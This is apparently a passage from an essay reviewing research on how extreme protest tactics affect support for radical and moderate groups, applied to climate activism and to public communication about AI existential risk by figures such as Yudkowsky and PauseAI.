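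Awareness is also hard to measure. About 60 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of organisations that the lab had made up. One reader suspected that the answers reflected a wish to seem well informed about the environment. The lab compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so a steady habit of bluffing would mostly cancel out. Someone who followed the summit closely might still have learned about both groups from the news. The lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policy, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to any such increase.

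With that answer, the finding stands but is less useful to campaigners. Friends of the Earth became a little more popular with people who had noticed the protests, but those people were no more willing to sign its petitions, give it money or come to its events. Support for climate policies rose across the whole sample. It rose slightly less among people who had noticed the protests, though chance could explain the difference. There was also weak evidence that people who already disliked the moderates' cause turned further against it.

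### What extreme protest costs

Feinberg and Willer had already published the main evidence on the other side. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), they and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. This held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, reports that the experiments had 3,399 participants in total and that the protests alienated supporters as well as neutral observers. According to the paper, people thought the protests immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and so identified with it less.

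This is consistent with the experiments on flanks, which found the same loss for the radical group and a smaller gain for another group. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on which group needs to succeed. A movement that relies on one moderate organisation to negotiate with ministers might accept the loss.

James Ozden of Social Change Lab objects that everyone in the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* had to read about a protest, whereas in real life a blockade gets far more coverage than a march. Suppose a march wins over 2 percent of the people who hear about it and a blockade only 1 percent. If ten times as many people hear about the blockade, it wins five times as many supporters.

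The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the blockade wins people over. If it loses 1 percent instead, ten times the coverage means ten times the loss. To find out which happens, researchers need a comparison group that reads about no extreme protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* included one. Compared with that group, people who read about activists blocking an office building or public transport, or damaging infrastructure, were less supportive of the activists' group, less willing to join the climate movement and less keen on policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the protest, the larger the losses. This counts against Ozden's argument, at least for changing minds. Publicity can still help in ways that a survey of attitudes doesn't measure, such as forcing a subject onto the political agenda.

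The same study looked for a gain to a moderate climate group and found none. Other results are mixed:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical wing raised support for the moderates among 485 people who read about a British university's catering. Among 455 who read about fracking in the United States, it lowered support for the radicals instead.
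- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German newspaper articles and 225,121 reader comments by how favourable they were to Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. When the newspapers wrote more about Last Generation, which blocks roads, their articles over the following month or so became more favourable to Fridays for Future than they otherwise would have been. Comments also became more favourable at left-leaning outlets,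 but less favourable at right-leaning ones. None of these changes showed up over longer periods.

People who comment on newspaper sites are an odd sample, but the pattern makes sense. Readers who like a cause have a reason to separate its reasonable members from its embarrassing ones, while readers who dislike it would rather not make that distinction. The American experiments found no such political split, perhaps because they described each group separately and neutrally.

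Taken together, extreme protest fairly reliably makes people like the protesters less. Any benefit to moderates is small and doesn't always appear.

### Who people believe about AI

No published experiment seems to have compared different speakers giving the same warning about AI, or one speaker giving it in different clothes or tones of voice. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public takes the danger less seriously after watching the people who warn of it quarrel.

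The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

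Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and eight left it unchanged.

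This is weak evidence against the fear that a blunt speaker will turn newcomers against the idea for good. But people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are not a hostile audience. They also started out far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median estimate was 5 percent. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and anyone who walked out in annoyance would be among them. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Above all, nobody else gave the talk, so there is no way to know whether a gentler speaker would have persuaded more people.

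In earlier studies, the speaker and the words both differed from item to item, so if one item worked better than another, the reason could have been the person, the argument or the outlet. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* covers surveys in which people watched Elon Musk or a CNN item about Stephen Hawking, or read a magazine article. The Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of Yudkowsky's TIME article with television interviews has the same flaw.

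Other researchers have tested messages without any speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four of 18 short messages and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Of six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. On jobs and children, plain statements of the risk also did better than appeals to consensus, which is mild evidence against trying to win people over by listing eminent supporters.

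A message can be the least compelling of four without putting people off. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received line, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. Different wording might have helped existential risk too, although that theme would have had to improve a lot to catch up.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national panel of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists worst, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The title "AI scientist" may therefore impress the public less than people who want professors on television suppose. But someone who thinks the field is reckless might listen closely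 to a member of it who agrees, and the survey didn't ask about scientists who warn of danger. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists, which suggests that AI had not yet become as partisan an issue as climate change.

### From motorways to podcasts

Yudkowsky writes books, gives interviews and asks for a worldwide ban. In the terms of the flank experiments, he combines moderate tactics with radical aims, a combination that Simpson and colleagues tested. When a peaceful group had radical aims instead of moderate ones, support for the other group was slightly higher in both experiments, by 0.22 on the seven-point scale and 1.75 on the 100-point one, but differences that small could easily be chance.

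This finding gives little support to the claim that Yudkowsky makes everyone else look reasonable, and it counts more strongly against the claim that he makes everyone else look mad. It may also understate the effect of aims, because the difference tested was smaller. Participants saw a gap of 46 points in radicalness between the two sets of climate tactics, but only 26 between the two sets of aims. The radical aims also hurt the group that held them, so the moderates' ratings are no reassurance to someone who wants the ban itself to become popular.

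Tone is harder to classify. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2017), an early version of the 2020 paper, includes "inflammatory rhetoric" in its definition of extreme tactics, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. That would cover Elmore calling Dean Ball a traitor, but probably not Yudkowsky sounding gloomy. The definition also includes anything "highly counter-normative", which might barely cover a steampunk outfit, though nobody has tested the effect of one.

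The biggest obstacle to applying this research is that its participants knew there were two groups, because they read about each by name, one straight after the other. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or turn into harm if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

The animal rights figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would have to tell the groups apart for the moderates to break even. Radical tactics raised the moderates' rating by 0.24 points and lowered the radicals' by 0.95. Suppose that people who confuse the groups mark the moderates down by the full 0.95, and let d be the share of the audience who can tell them apart. The moderates break even when 0.24d = 0.95(1 − d), so d is about 80 percent. If confused people mark them down by only half as much, d is about two-thirds.

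Either figure looks optimistic for AI risk. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum blamed PauseAI for something Stop AI had done, and Kuperman mistook Shapira's personal channel for Doom Debates, even though both of them follow the subject far more closely than most people do. If an audience has heard of only one person who worries about AI, he can't make a moderate look better by comparison, because the audience doesn't know of any.

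Moderates can try to make the difference clearer. The groups in the flank experiments never mentioned each other, and Simpson and colleagues suspect that the peaceful group would have gained more by openly disowning the radical one. If so, a public break can help the group that makes it. This supports PauseAI's email and counts against the idea that open quarrels only help opponents. But a break can only influence people who hear about it and can remember which group was which, and remembering is hard when both groups have the same name.

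The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could film a professor and a self-taught writer reading the same script about AI risk, varying whether each wears a jacket or goggles and whether each sounds calm or angry. A week later, they could ask viewers how dangerous they think AI is, what they want governments to do, and whether they would listen to someone else on the subject. If answers vary as much as in the climate experiment, detecting a four-point difference would take about 770 people on each side of a comparison. Another 770 could watch an unrelated video to measure what people think without hearing a spokesperson, a baseline that Yudkowsky's critics and defenders were guessing at in 2023.
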